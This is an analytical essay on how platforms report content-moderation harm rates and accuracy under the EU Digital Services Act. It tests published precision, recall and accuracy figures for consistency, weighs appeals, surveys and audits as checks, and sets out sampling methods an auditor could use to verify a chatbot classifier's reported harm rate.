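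The share of detected violations that software found before users complained is easy to confuse with the software's recall. YouTube (2021) announced that its automated systems detected 94% of the violating content on the service, but a platform can only calculate this percentage for violations that somebody found. Suppose a service has 1,000 violating videos, of which software finds 94, users report 6, and 900 go unnoticed. The platform can report 94%, although the software's recall is 9.4%. If users gave up on reporting and flagged only three videos instead of six, the figure would rise to 97%.

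Prevalence by views is a much closer measure of users' exposure to harm. YouTube used the same announcement to launch its violative view rate, which was then 0.16–0.18% of views, more than 70% below the rate in the same quarter of 2017. YouTube calculates the rate by sampling views and having people review the videos, so it includes videos that the software missed. However, it leaves out spam, and it changes when the rules change. It also doesn't measure mistaken removals, since a platform that deleted every video would have a rate of zero.

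### When Meta's nudity removals doubled

Removal counts can be hard to interpret even alongside appeals. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, looks at a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this content, Meta might have become better at finding it, or its systems might have begun to block innocent posts. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy, a former trust and safety data scientist at the design company Canva, takes this as a sign that Meta wrongly blocked more posts than before.

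That is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't mean that Meta's systems had become less precise. If 5% of its actions were mistakes both before and after the jump, an increase from about 33 million actions to 66.6 million would raise the number of mistakes from 1.7 million to 3.3 million, and successful appeals could double for that reason alone. To tell whether precision fell, we would need to know what share of Meta's actions were correct. Davy points out that appeals can't be used to measure this, because many people never appeal and some groups are much more willing to appeal than others.

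In 2019 an independent group of experts that Facebook had commissioned to assess its transparency reports recommended that it publish precision and recall for both its software and its human reviewers. The group also wanted Facebook to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but not as its only public measure of accuracy. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally. The objection has some merit, since trained reviewers often disagree about difficult posts, but Facebook could have addressed it by publishing how often its reviewers agreed.

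### One legal duty, many indicators

Davy argues that the Digital Services Act (DSA) largely turned the platforms' voluntary choices into law. In its 2020 consultation, the European Commission asked companies which figures they already published, and the list in its questionnaire closely resembles the one in the final law. The main exception was the duty to give indicators of accuracy for automated moderation. Before the Commission introduced common forms, companies interpreted that duty in many ways, sometimes within one report. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, contains these indicators:

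| Service | What Google measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | Fully automated decisions that Google overturned after human review | 0.17% |
| Search | Typical precision of its newer systems for detecting web spam | About 99% |
| Maps | Accuracy on a random sample of contributions that people checked | 88% |
| Play (apps) | Automated actions that Google reversed after a developer's appeal | Under 1% |
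| Shopping | Automated actions that Google overturned after an appeal | Under 0.05% |
| YouTube | Share of views that went to violating videos, second quarter | 0.14–0.15% |

Google Maps appears to have the least accurate software, but its accuracy figure is one of the most informative. Google's reviewers checked a random sample of all user contributions, so they could find both wrongly removed content and violations the software had missed. For Shopping, by contrast, Google counted a mistake only if somebody appealed and won. For Maps, Google also published a 95% confidence interval, from 81% to 92%, and separate results for 26 languages. Accuracy was 93% in English and 72% in Maltese, a difference far too large to be sampling error.

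YouTube's indicator measures users' exposure to violating videos, not the accuracy of its detection software. Google argued that the rate is still a good sign of how well its systems protect users, because the software detects the overwhelming majority of the violations Google finds. But a low rate could also result from users rarely uploading or watching such videos.

Simple counts were unreliable too. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the removals listed by category in Instagram's first four DSA reports. In the first, the categories added up to 71.4 million fewer removals than the published total of 76.3 million, so readers couldn't tell why Instagram had removed 94% of the content. The gap had shrunk to about 2% by the fourth report. Much of the original gap may have been spam, which had no category in the first report and made up most of the removals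 in the second. HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025) gives a similar example from Facebook, where about 45% of users' notices in one 2024 report fell under "other illegal content".

### The first figures on the EU's common forms

Companies published the first reports using the common forms in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare how many moderation decisions platforms made about, for instance, scams or the protection of minors. This helps researchers, but a platform that made twice as many decisions about scams as another could have twice as many scams or a better system for finding them.

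Davy had thought it unlikely that measures such as precision and recall would appear in the ordinary DSA reports, but the common forms require them. Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for eight platforms in their May 2026 study. As percentages, they are:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
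| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, the table would mean that X's software is excellent, Facebook's misses almost half of all violations, and YouTube's misses nearly every violation outside ads.

The law requires platforms to break these figures down by language, but not all of them did. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn 22 and X only 7. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's breakdown as by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown, probably because most of its content is visual. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. The auditor EY had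 already recommended that YouTube report by language, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, because people in Belgium, for example, post in Dutch, French, German and English, among other languages. Without a breakdown by language, a good average can hide a very bad result in one language. If software catches 91% of violations in the large languages and 40% in a small one that accounts for 2% of all violations, its overall recall is still 90%.

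Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU's public database, where platforms must record each moderation decision. The two should agree, but YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions against user content under its terms and on its own initiative, while the database held 0.17 million. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions following notices of illegal content, but the database held about 1.76 million. Facebook's totals for own-initiative actions were much closer, at 172 million in the report and 184 million in the database.

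The contradictions about automation matter most for the accuracy figures, because readers can't know which decisions those figures cover if a company is inconsistent about which ones its software made alone. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. Pinterest reported that software alone took a very high share of its actions, but it described the decisions in 99% of its database records as only partly automated.

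### Do the three figures fit together?

Anyone can use the numbers in Trujillo and colleagues' table alone to check whether a platform's accuracy, precision and recall could describe the same set of items. Their paper does not include this test.

Let A stand for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, each written as a number between 0 and 1. For every violating item in the set, the software misses 1 − R items on average. It correctly flags R items and flags R ÷ P in total, so it raises R ÷ P − R false alarms. Misses and false alarms together come to 1 − 2R + R ÷ P for each violating item. Across the whole set, the share of wrong decisions is 1 − A. Dividing one by the other gives the share of items that must have been violating:

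**implied share of violating items = (1 − A) ÷ (1 − 2R + R ÷ P)**

These are the results, with a range where rounding in the published figures makes a noticeable difference:

| Platform | Implied share of violating items | Range after allowing for rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Close to 0% | 0–1% |
| Instagram | Close to 0% | 0–2% |
| LinkedIn | 7% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 74% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 145% | 128–164% |
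| TikTok | 96% | 95–98% |
| X | 75% | 74–76% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | |
| YouTube (ads) | 59% | |

Facebook and Instagram pass the test. Their accuracy can't be exactly 100% when the software misses so many violations, but it can round to 100% if violations are rare. Their low recall is therefore no reason to think their software is worse than TikTok's or X's. One would expect low recall from a company that looked for violations its software had missed, although Meta may have used another method that gives similar figures.

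YouTube's three numbers are also mathematically possible, but they imply that its software flags almost nothing. In a million items, about 10,800 would be violating, and the software would flag 19, of which 16 would be correct. Software that flagged nothing would also be 98.9% accurate. If YouTube's software took even half of the 30 million actions in its report at that rate, it must have checked about 800 billion items in six months, which is hard to believe.

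A more likely explanation is that YouTube entered its violative view rate in the recall column. The 0.15% figure is about the same as that rate in the second quarter of 2025, and Google had used the rate as its accuracy indicator in the previous report. Trujillo and colleagues mention that YouTube entered ranges instead of single values in this part of the form, and Google also publishes the violative view rate as a range. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation, and the match could be a coincidence. If this explanation is right, YouTube's recall is unknown, and the figure it reported is one that should be low, whereas the other platforms' recall figures should be high.

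TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the items broke its rules, which can't be true of all content on TikTok. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, which describes the same figures, TikTok said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions proved accurate. So TikTok's "recall" seems to cover only the violations TikTok dealt with, and to measure the share of them that software handled alone.

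The arithmetic supports this reading. Suppose TikTok removes 1,000 violating posts, 938 by software and 62 by human moderators. At a precision of 97.6%, the software also wrongly removes 23 harmless posts. It has then made the right decision on 938 of 1,023 posts, or 91.7%. TikTok reported an accuracy of 91.8%, and rounding could explain the difference. The calculation doesn't seem to include violating posts that nobody removed.

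The two definitions could give very different recall figures for the same performance. On a platform with 1,000 violating posts, software might remove 520, people might find another 30, and 450 might stay online undetected. The platform's recall would be 52% by the usual definition, the same as Facebook's, but 95% by TikTok's apparent definition.

This version of recall can also rise when a platform gets worse at finding harm. If TikTok's moderators found only 31 of the violating posts instead of 62, its figure would rise from 93.8% to 96.8%, even though more violating posts would stay online. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that software alone made 94.1% of its removals. The increase from 93.8% to 94.1% is tiny and may have causes other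 than the drop in moderators, but it is not evidence that the software detects more.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy for its software, but these figures can't all describe the same set of items. At 94% precision, 6% of the flagged items were false alarms, so false alarms can't exceed 6% of all items. At 95% recall, the software missed 5% of the violating items, so misses can't exceed 5% of all items. Errors can therefore make up at most 11% of the set, and accuracy must be at least 89%, or 88% allowing for rounding.

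Simple averaging doesn't explain the discrepancy either. If Snapchat calculated the three figures for each country or system and then averaged them, the minimum of 89% would still apply, provided that each country or system had the same weight in all three averages. Snapchat must therefore have used different items, weights or definitions for the three figures, unless one of them is a mistake. Any of these is possible when a company combines software that checks images with software that checks text or accounts. The contextual notes that Trujillo and colleagues describe explain why Snapchat reported by country, but not this discrepancy. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published the original report on 27 February 2026 and replaced it with its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, so anyone who repeats the test needs to know which version the figures come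 from.

For Pinterest, X and YouTube's ads, the implied shares lie between 59% and 75%. These shares are plausible for content that software or users had already picked out as suspicious, but absurdly high for everything on a platform. Recall measured on such preselected content leaves out violations that neither software nor users noticed. Pooling may also distort the implied share, because a company that averages results for all new posts with results for reported posts gets figures that describe neither group. A platform could remove most of this doubt by explaining how it chose the items and publishing the four counts behind its figures (correct flags, false alarms, misses and items correctly left alone).

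Most of the largest platforms published another round of reports in August 2026, according to the list in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. These reports provide a second set of figures to test.

### What appeals add

Appeals bring in the judgement of someone outside the platform's moderation system, but the resulting error rate depends heavily on the denominator. On Google Shopping, merchants and other users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in the first half of 2025. Google overturned 71% of the appealed actions it decided, or less than 0.05% of all automated actions. As an estimate of the software's error rate, 71% is probably much too high, because merchants who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. The 0.05% figure is probably too low, because some merchants whose products Google wrongly blocked won't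 have appealed.

Google's figures for ads suggest how far an overturn rate can fall below the actual error rate. For the first half of 2025, Google reported overturning 0.17% of its fully automated decisions on ads after human review. For the second half, flags on YouTube ads had a precision of 96.3%, so 3.7% of them were wrong, over 20 times the overturn rate. The two figures don't cover exactly the same ads or the same months, but one would expect a gap in this direction if most mistaken decisions never reach a human reviewer.

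Reversals may also concern something other than harmful content. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed its original decision in 56% of the complaints where it either upheld or reversed one. Google says most of these reversals lifted restrictions on creators' earnings.

The number of appeals also depends on how easy it is to make one. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta doesn't give users adequate ways to challenge its moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A platform with a confusing appeals page could have few reversals for that reason alone. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms' decisions were overturned nearly 50 million times in two years. That may be a small share of all decisions, since eight platforms filed 630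 million with the EU's database in six months.

Decisions by outside bodies are more independent. Under the DSA, users can take a dispute to a certified body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose decisions don't bind the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. When its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases:

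| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

These percentages exclude 7,378 cases in which the platform didn't supply the content and the centre decided for the user by default. Users won 88% of decisions when those cases are included. The figure without them is much better evidence of mistakes, because a default decision shows only that the platform didn't supply the content. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives an overturn rate of 52% for the EU's dispute bodies combined.

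Even the 59% is not an error rate for platforms' decisions in general, because people are more likely to dispute a decision when they think they are right. Nearly half of the decisions about posts left online were in cases brought by three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it, and that deliberately look for posts platforms should have removed. Platforms could bias the figure in the opposite direction if they supplied content more quickly in cases they expected to win, though they may also have other reasons for withholding it. In *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube says that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. The two have since reached an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

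The centre overturned 187 of the Facebook removals it examined, or 55%, while Facebook reported a precision of 96% for its automated moderation. Both figures can be right because Facebook moderates so much content. It reported taking 172 million actions in six months on its own initiative under its terms. If all of them had been automated removals and 96% had been correct, Facebook would still have made nearly seven million mistakes. Even at a precision of 99.99%, it would have made about 17,000, far more than the 187 the centre found.

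The cases are more useful for showing where the software or the reviewers fail. The Slovak organisation digiQ brought disputes about posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the disputes it could examine. This figure is not the share of Slovak hate speech that platforms miss, but a regulator could reasonably respond to it by asking each platform for its recall in Slovak. TikTok reported by country, so it might have to calculate its Slovak recall first.

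### What users see

Appeals and disputes cover only people who take action. Davy compares the missing information to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists estimate it partly by asking people whether they have been victims. Platforms can likewise ask a random sample of users what they encountered in the past week, including things that no classifier flagged and no user reported.

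A survey can produce a much higher percentage than prevalence by views, and both can be correct. In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up about 0.2% of views on Facebook. At that rate, someone who saw 1,000 posts a week would see two such posts on average. If the platform showed them to users at random, about 86% of people who saw that many posts would see at least one in a week. If it showed them all to the same tenth of users, 90% would see none and the rest would see about 20 each. Prevalence would be 0.2% in both cases, but a survey could help distinguish them.

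Surveys have their own errors. People forget what they saw or remember it as more recent than it was, and those who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer. Respondents also use their own idea of harm, so they may report a cruel comment that the platform's rules allow. This makes surveys a poor test of how well a platform enforces its rules, but it can help a regulator interested in users' exposure to harm, because surveys can pick up harms that the platform left out of its policy.

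Leaked internal estimates occasionally provide another comparison. Davy cites Meta documents in which the company estimated that 10% of its advertising revenue came from scammers. Meta responded that the documents gave "a selective view" of its approach to fraud. The estimate could be too high, and scammers' share of revenue may differ from their share of ads or views because they may pay more or less than other advertisers to reach each person. But a count of removed ads can't be used to estimate scammers' share of revenue, because Meta could remove millions of scam ads whether that share was 1% or 10%.

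## How a reported rate can be checked

Published figures alone can show that something is wrong, as Snapchat's did, but finding the true rate requires someone to read a sample of the content. How much they have to read depends mainly on whether they are checking for false alarms or missed harm.

### A check from start to finish

Take the chatbot service with a million conversations, of which the classifier flags 6,343. The company reports a harm rate of 0.63%. An outside auditor could check it in seven steps:

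1. The company states its claim, for example that fewer than 0.7% of last quarter's conversations broke its policy.
2. It fixes the population, such as all conversations as users saw them, and gives the auditor a complete numbered list.
3. The auditor draws an audit sample that takes some conversations from every band of classifier scores and a larger share of those with high scores.
4. Two people from outside the company label each conversation without seeing the classifier's verdict, and a third settles disagreements.
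5. The auditor compares their labels with the classifier's to estimate its precision and recall.
6. The auditor calculates the true rate from the labels, or corrects the reported rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula.
7. The company publishes the result with a confidence interval, the policy, the threshold and the classifier version, so that a later auditor can run an overlap test.

If the company draws the sample itself, it can leave out awkward conversations. Labellers who receive 500 flagged conversations in one batch will soon guess what the classifier decided, so the auditor should mix flagged and unflagged ones. The auditor also has to choose the sample size in advance because, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed. A company that kept labelling until the rate looked good would publish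 an interval that was too favourable.

### Precision is cheap and recall is expensive

Of the 6,343 flagged conversations, 1,350 are truly harmful. The auditor doesn't know this, but would find about 106 harmful conversations by labelling 500 of the flagged ones. That gives an estimated precision of 21%, with a margin of error under four percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes.

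The classifier also missed 150 harmful conversations among the 993,657 it didn't flag. If the auditor labels 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations, there is a 47% chance that none is harmful. By the rule of three, if none of *n* randomly chosen items is harmful, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3 ÷ *n*. If the auditor finds no harm in the 5,000, that limit is 0.06%, or about 600 missed conversations. Even if the auditor knew that the classifier had caught exactly 1,350 harmful conversations, the classifier's recall could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

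If the auditor finds one harmful conversation instead of none, the estimate becomes about 200 missed conversations and a recall of 87%, though the true recall could be as low as 59%. The recall estimate is therefore much more uncertain than the precision estimate, even though it takes ten times as much labelling.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly chosen items people must label to estimate a rate to within 20% of its value:

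| True rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

The share of harmful conversations among the unflagged ones in the example is only 0.015%, so it would take even more.

One proposed method is to sort the content into bands by classifier score and sample each band separately. People first label a few items from every band, then label more from the bands where the labels vary most. A poor classifier makes this less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people label every sampled item. In a simulation with comments from news sites, the best version of the method halved the number of labels needed.

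Wei and colleagues also tried the method on six Reddit communities, where it would have reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderators had removed 10% of personal attacks in a politics community and 84% in a legal advice community. These are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't see the removed comments and had to assume that all of them were personal attacks. Personal attacks were also common, at 1.5% to 7% of the comments still visible, so a few thousand labels were enough.

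For the chatbot service, an auditor with 5,000 labels might divide them like this:

| Score | Conversations | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1 | 700 | 200 | 171 | 599 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1,350 | 300 | 100 | 450 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4,290 | 500 | 35 | 300 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 15,070 | 1,000 | 6 | 90 |
| Below 0.3 | 978,590 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **5,000** | **312** | **1,439** |

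The estimate for the top four bands is accurate to within about 145 conversations. By the rule of three, the lowest band could still contain up to 980 harmful conversations. The true harm rate is therefore probably between 0.13% and 0.26%. A simple random sample of 5,000 would find seven or eight harmful conversations, and with eight the interval would be 0.07% to 0.32%. Sampling by score improves the lower limit a great deal but improves the upper limit, which a regulator would usually worry about, much less.

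The lowest band also magnifies labellers' mistakes, because each conversation sampled from it stands for 326 others. If labellers wrongly label one in a thousand harmless conversations as harmful, they will make about three such mistakes in this band and wrongly add nearly 1,000 to the estimated number of harmful conversations. An expert should recheck every conversation labelled harmful in this band and some of those labelled harmless, since a missed harmful conversation has the same weight.

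### Using the classifier's labels as well

The auditor can also use the main alternative to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). With 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the estimate of a harm rate is:

**estimated rate = average classifier label over all items + average of (human label − classifier label) in a random audit sample**

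Suppose people label 20,000 conversations chosen at random. The classifier will have raised about 100 false alarms among them and missed three harmful conversations. It therefore counts about 97 more harmful conversations than the human labels do, which overstates the rate by 97 ÷ 20,000, or 0.485 percentage points. Subtracting that from the reported 0.634% gives 0.149%, very close to the true 0.15%.

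The method corrects the classifier's bias however bad the classifier is, but it gives a narrower interval than human labels alone only if the human-minus-classifier differences vary less than the human labels do. In the example they vary more. For a rare harm, the variance of the human labels is close to the share of harmful conversations, here 1,500 per million, and the variance of the differences is close to the share of errors, here 5,143 per million (4,993 false alarms and 150 misses). The interval is therefore nearly twice as wide as with human labels alone, much as it was with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

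Missed conversations count in both totals, so for a rare harm the method helps if more than about half of the flags are right. At the strictest threshold in the earlier example, 0.95, 86% of flags were right, but the classifier missed most of the harm and the flagged share was less than half the true rate. The combined estimate would still have an interval about 18% narrower than one based on the human labels alone.

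Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, report that their weighted version is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. In the example the best weight for the classifier's labels is about 0.21:

| Method, with 20,000 random labels | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.054 |
| Unweighted combination | ±0.100 |
| Weighted combination | ±0.048 |

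The weighted version makes 20,000 labels as informative as about 24,600, a modest improvement. The guarantee holds only if the classifier's verdicts are independent of the audit data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the company trains its classifier on the audited conversations, the classifier will do better on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The company can use the labels to improve its next classifier, but it then needs new labels to check that classifier.

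### A system in daily use

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has done much of this every day for over a year. Items with more views or higher risk scores from Pinterest's safety models are more likely to be sampled, but every item has some chance. A language model labels the sample, and the calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be chosen.

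For the same number of labels, sampling by risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it narrowed the interval around the estimated rate by about 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, to favour high scores much more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as ordinary sampling by risk score did, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

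Pinterest doesn't use its enforcement models to label the sample, so a post that its filters miss can still count towards the rate. People check a random subset of each day's sample, and Pinterest stores the versions of the model, prompt and policy used to produce each figure. Pinterest applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the labelling model's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The chatbot classifier in the example would be far past that point, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a measured rate of 0.63%.

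Pinterest's procedure could bias its series of rates downward. When the rate rises unexpectedly, experts recheck the violations that most affect the estimate before the company accepts the rise as real. As with OpenAI's review of flagged answers, these corrections can only lower the rate, so an unexpected fall should be rechecked too, starting with items labelled harmless.

Dobi and colleagues also found that for many policies, day-to-day changes in the rate came less from sampling error than from ambiguous cases and shifts in what people posted. More labels would not reduce the changes from those two sources. Their checks show how closely the labels follow Pinterest's written policy. Outsiders can't repeat the checks because Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential.

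### What the EU's audits checked

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit each year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analysed the first 19 audit reports, from 2024. The basic duty to report on moderation includes reporting the accuracy indicators. The auditors found that 12 services complied with this duty, three partly complied and three did not comply. They couldn't reach a conclusion about the remaining service, LinkedIn.

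The failures varied. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own method to its internal data and got numbers that differed from the published ones. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems and steps behind its figures, so its auditor couldn't design a way to verify them. X left out error rates for its automated systems. Facebook and Instagram told their auditor that they had miscalculated some figures about their moderators.

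Auditors found fewer problems in the second round. In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services, 22% of opinions on the basic reporting duty were negative, down from 31% a year earlier. Some companies' reports still had no accuracy or error indicators, and some published figures didn't match the company's source data. KPMG audited Amazon, AliExpress and TikTok in the first round, so it is not a neutral observer, though its findings are critical of the platforms.

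The overall verdicts are less informative than they look, because failing a single obligation is enough for a negative opinion. Nineteen of the 23 services received one. Google points out that its five services met 331 of the 352 obligations that the accounting firm EY audited and still got five negative opinions. Some of the failures concerned matters unrelated to harm rates, such as translating terms of service.

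A passed audit can be just as hard to interpret. EY found that YouTube complied in all material respects with the extra reporting duties for very large platforms, using a test that allowed errors of up to 5%. That tolerance is reasonable for a count of user complaints. But if an auditor applied it to the labels behind a harm rate, the chatbot classifier would pass easily because it mislabels only about one conversation in 200, even though the company reports more than four times the true rate.

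Auditors also often measured platforms against the platforms' own benchmarks. YouTube, for example, had set itself four days to send each moderation decision to the EU's database, because the law requires only that this happen "without undue delay". According to Zornetta, few auditors systematically compared transparency reports with the database. X's auditor passed the company's database submissions even though X had reported 19,828 automated actions under its terms and the database listed none as automated.

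### Testing a judge on known answers

Auditors could also test a classifier on cases whose answers they already know. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a set of 49 prompts and responses for testing language models that judge whether a chatbot complies with rules on topics such as privacy and transparency. Each case has four yes-or-no questions. The expected answers draw on sources such as decisions by the French data protection authority, so the test compares the judges with regulators' standards as one researcher interpreted them.

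Four small models gave the expected answer between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The weakest, Mistral 7B, scored 51.5% in all three question orders, while the best, Phi-4-mini, fell by 11.2 points in one of the other orders. Mistral would have ranked higher on consistency alone, so Dussert measures reliability and validity separately.

The test's 49 cases are enough to expose a bad judge but too few to measure a good one precisely. Even if all 196 answers were independent, the best model's score would have a margin of error of more than six points either way. The models were also tiny by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about the judges that large companies use, though the method would work just as well on those judges.

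These checks verified quite different things:

| Check | What it verified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando's 2024 audit | The arithmetic | A recount gave different numbers |
| LinkedIn's 2024 audit | The process | The auditor couldn't establish how LinkedIn produced its figures |
| YouTube's 2025 audit, on the extra reporting duties | The process and the content of the report | Compliant, with advice to report by language |
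| Pinterest's human reviews | The labels, against company policy | A rate goes into use only if the error is within set limits |
| The Reddit study | Recall, against the researchers' definition of personal attacks | At most 10% to 84% |
| Dussert's 49 cases | The judges' validity, against answers based on regulators' standards | 51.5% to 69.1% agreement |

Only the last of these checks begins to test whether the label means what a regulator intends, and it doesn't estimate a rate. An auditor could verify the arithmetic and process behind a harm rate without error and still approve a number that leaves out most of the harm a legislature had in mind.

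### Privacy, cost, independence and abuse

The most serious objection to these audits is that reviewers must read private conversations. In the sample of 5,000, at least 3,000 conversations would come from people who almost certainly did nothing wrong, and some would be about their health or marriages. Pinterest reduces the problem by labelling content without users' identities and by restricting who can see the samples and how long it keeps them. Anonymity is harder to protect with a chatbot, because a conversation can identify its author even without a name, and removing too much detail can hide the harm. A reasonable compromise would be to have a few vetted reviewers work on the company's premises and take away only the labels. This would still intrude on users' privacy, so regulators should reserve such audits for harms serious enough to justify the intrusion.

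If two people each spend three minutes on each of 5,000 conversations, the labelling takes 500 hours. A company with 45 million users can afford that, but a start-up may struggle, and a random sample of 96,000 would take 9,600 hours. Wei and colleagues also treat excessive labelling as a legal problem, because EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business and a reporting duty has to be proportionate. Language models can do much of the labelling. Pinterest says using them cut its labelling costs by more than 90%, though people still have to check a sample of the models' labels.

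Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company chooses and pays them. The EU's rules forbid fees that depend on the result, exclude firms that sold the company other services in the previous year, and limit an auditor to ten consecutive years. Auditors have issued many negative opinions, which suggests they are willing to criticise their clients. Their heavy reliance on documents and benchmarks supplied by the company is probably a larger weakness. A regulator could reduce both problems by appointing the auditor and charging the company for the work.

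Companies also argue that detailed figures help people evade detection, and some do. A scammer can't tell from an overall recall of 70% which scams get through, but a recall of 20% in Slovak shows that most scams in Slovak do. Thresholds and test items are even more useful to an abuser. This risk is a good reason to withhold such details from the public, but not from a regulator checking the rate. The company could publish the overall rate, its interval and the method, and give the sensitive details to the regulator in confidence.

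### What regulators could require

Regulators have at least four ways to make harm rates easier to check:

| Option | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common test items | How different classifiers label the same content | Companies can train on the items, and live content differs |
| Prescribed definitions | Whether two companies' figures mean the same thing | A company can follow the definition and still make mistakes |
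| Samples held by the regulator | The rate in live use, including harm the classifier missed | Privacy and labelling costs |
| User surveys | What people say they experienced, including harms outside the taxonomy | Faulty memory, and too few cases of rare harms |

The easiest way to measure recall, the share of harmful conversations a classifier flags, is to test every classifier on the same items. With 1,000 harmful items, a regulator could estimate a recall of 80% to within 2.5 points, whereas a sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations from live traffic only narrowed recall to between 69% and 100%. But a classifier may do worse on real conversations than on the test. The regulator would also have to keep the items secret and replace them regularly.

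Prescribing definitions costs almost nothing by comparison. Wei and colleagues argue that the EU should read "accuracy" as precision and recall, because precision reflects how well free expression is protected and recall reflects how well people are protected from discriminatory content. The EU's forms now include both measures but don't define them. Wei and colleagues would leave some choices open, because a measure based on posts may suit Reddit and one based on views may suit Snapchat. They also warn that measuring recall for illegal content is feasible only if someone can turn the law into instructions that people without legal training can apply. Zornetta also wants common criteria for the audits, so that platforms no longer set the standards by which auditors judge them.

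A regulator-held sample is the only one of the four that can directly check the rate in live use. To prevent tampering, the company should hand over its full list of conversation ID numbers before the regulator draws any at random. Surveys can't replace such a sample for rare harms. If a harm affects 0.15% of users, a survey of 2,000 people will include about three affected users. The same survey could be very informative about scams or insults, which many users encounter.

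Regulators should define the harm first, because the other checks are hard to interpret without a definition. A regulator concerned about chatbots that encourage suicide could publish examples that define the harm, test every company's classifier each year on the same secret items, and sample live conversations only from the largest services and from any company whose classifier did badly on the test.
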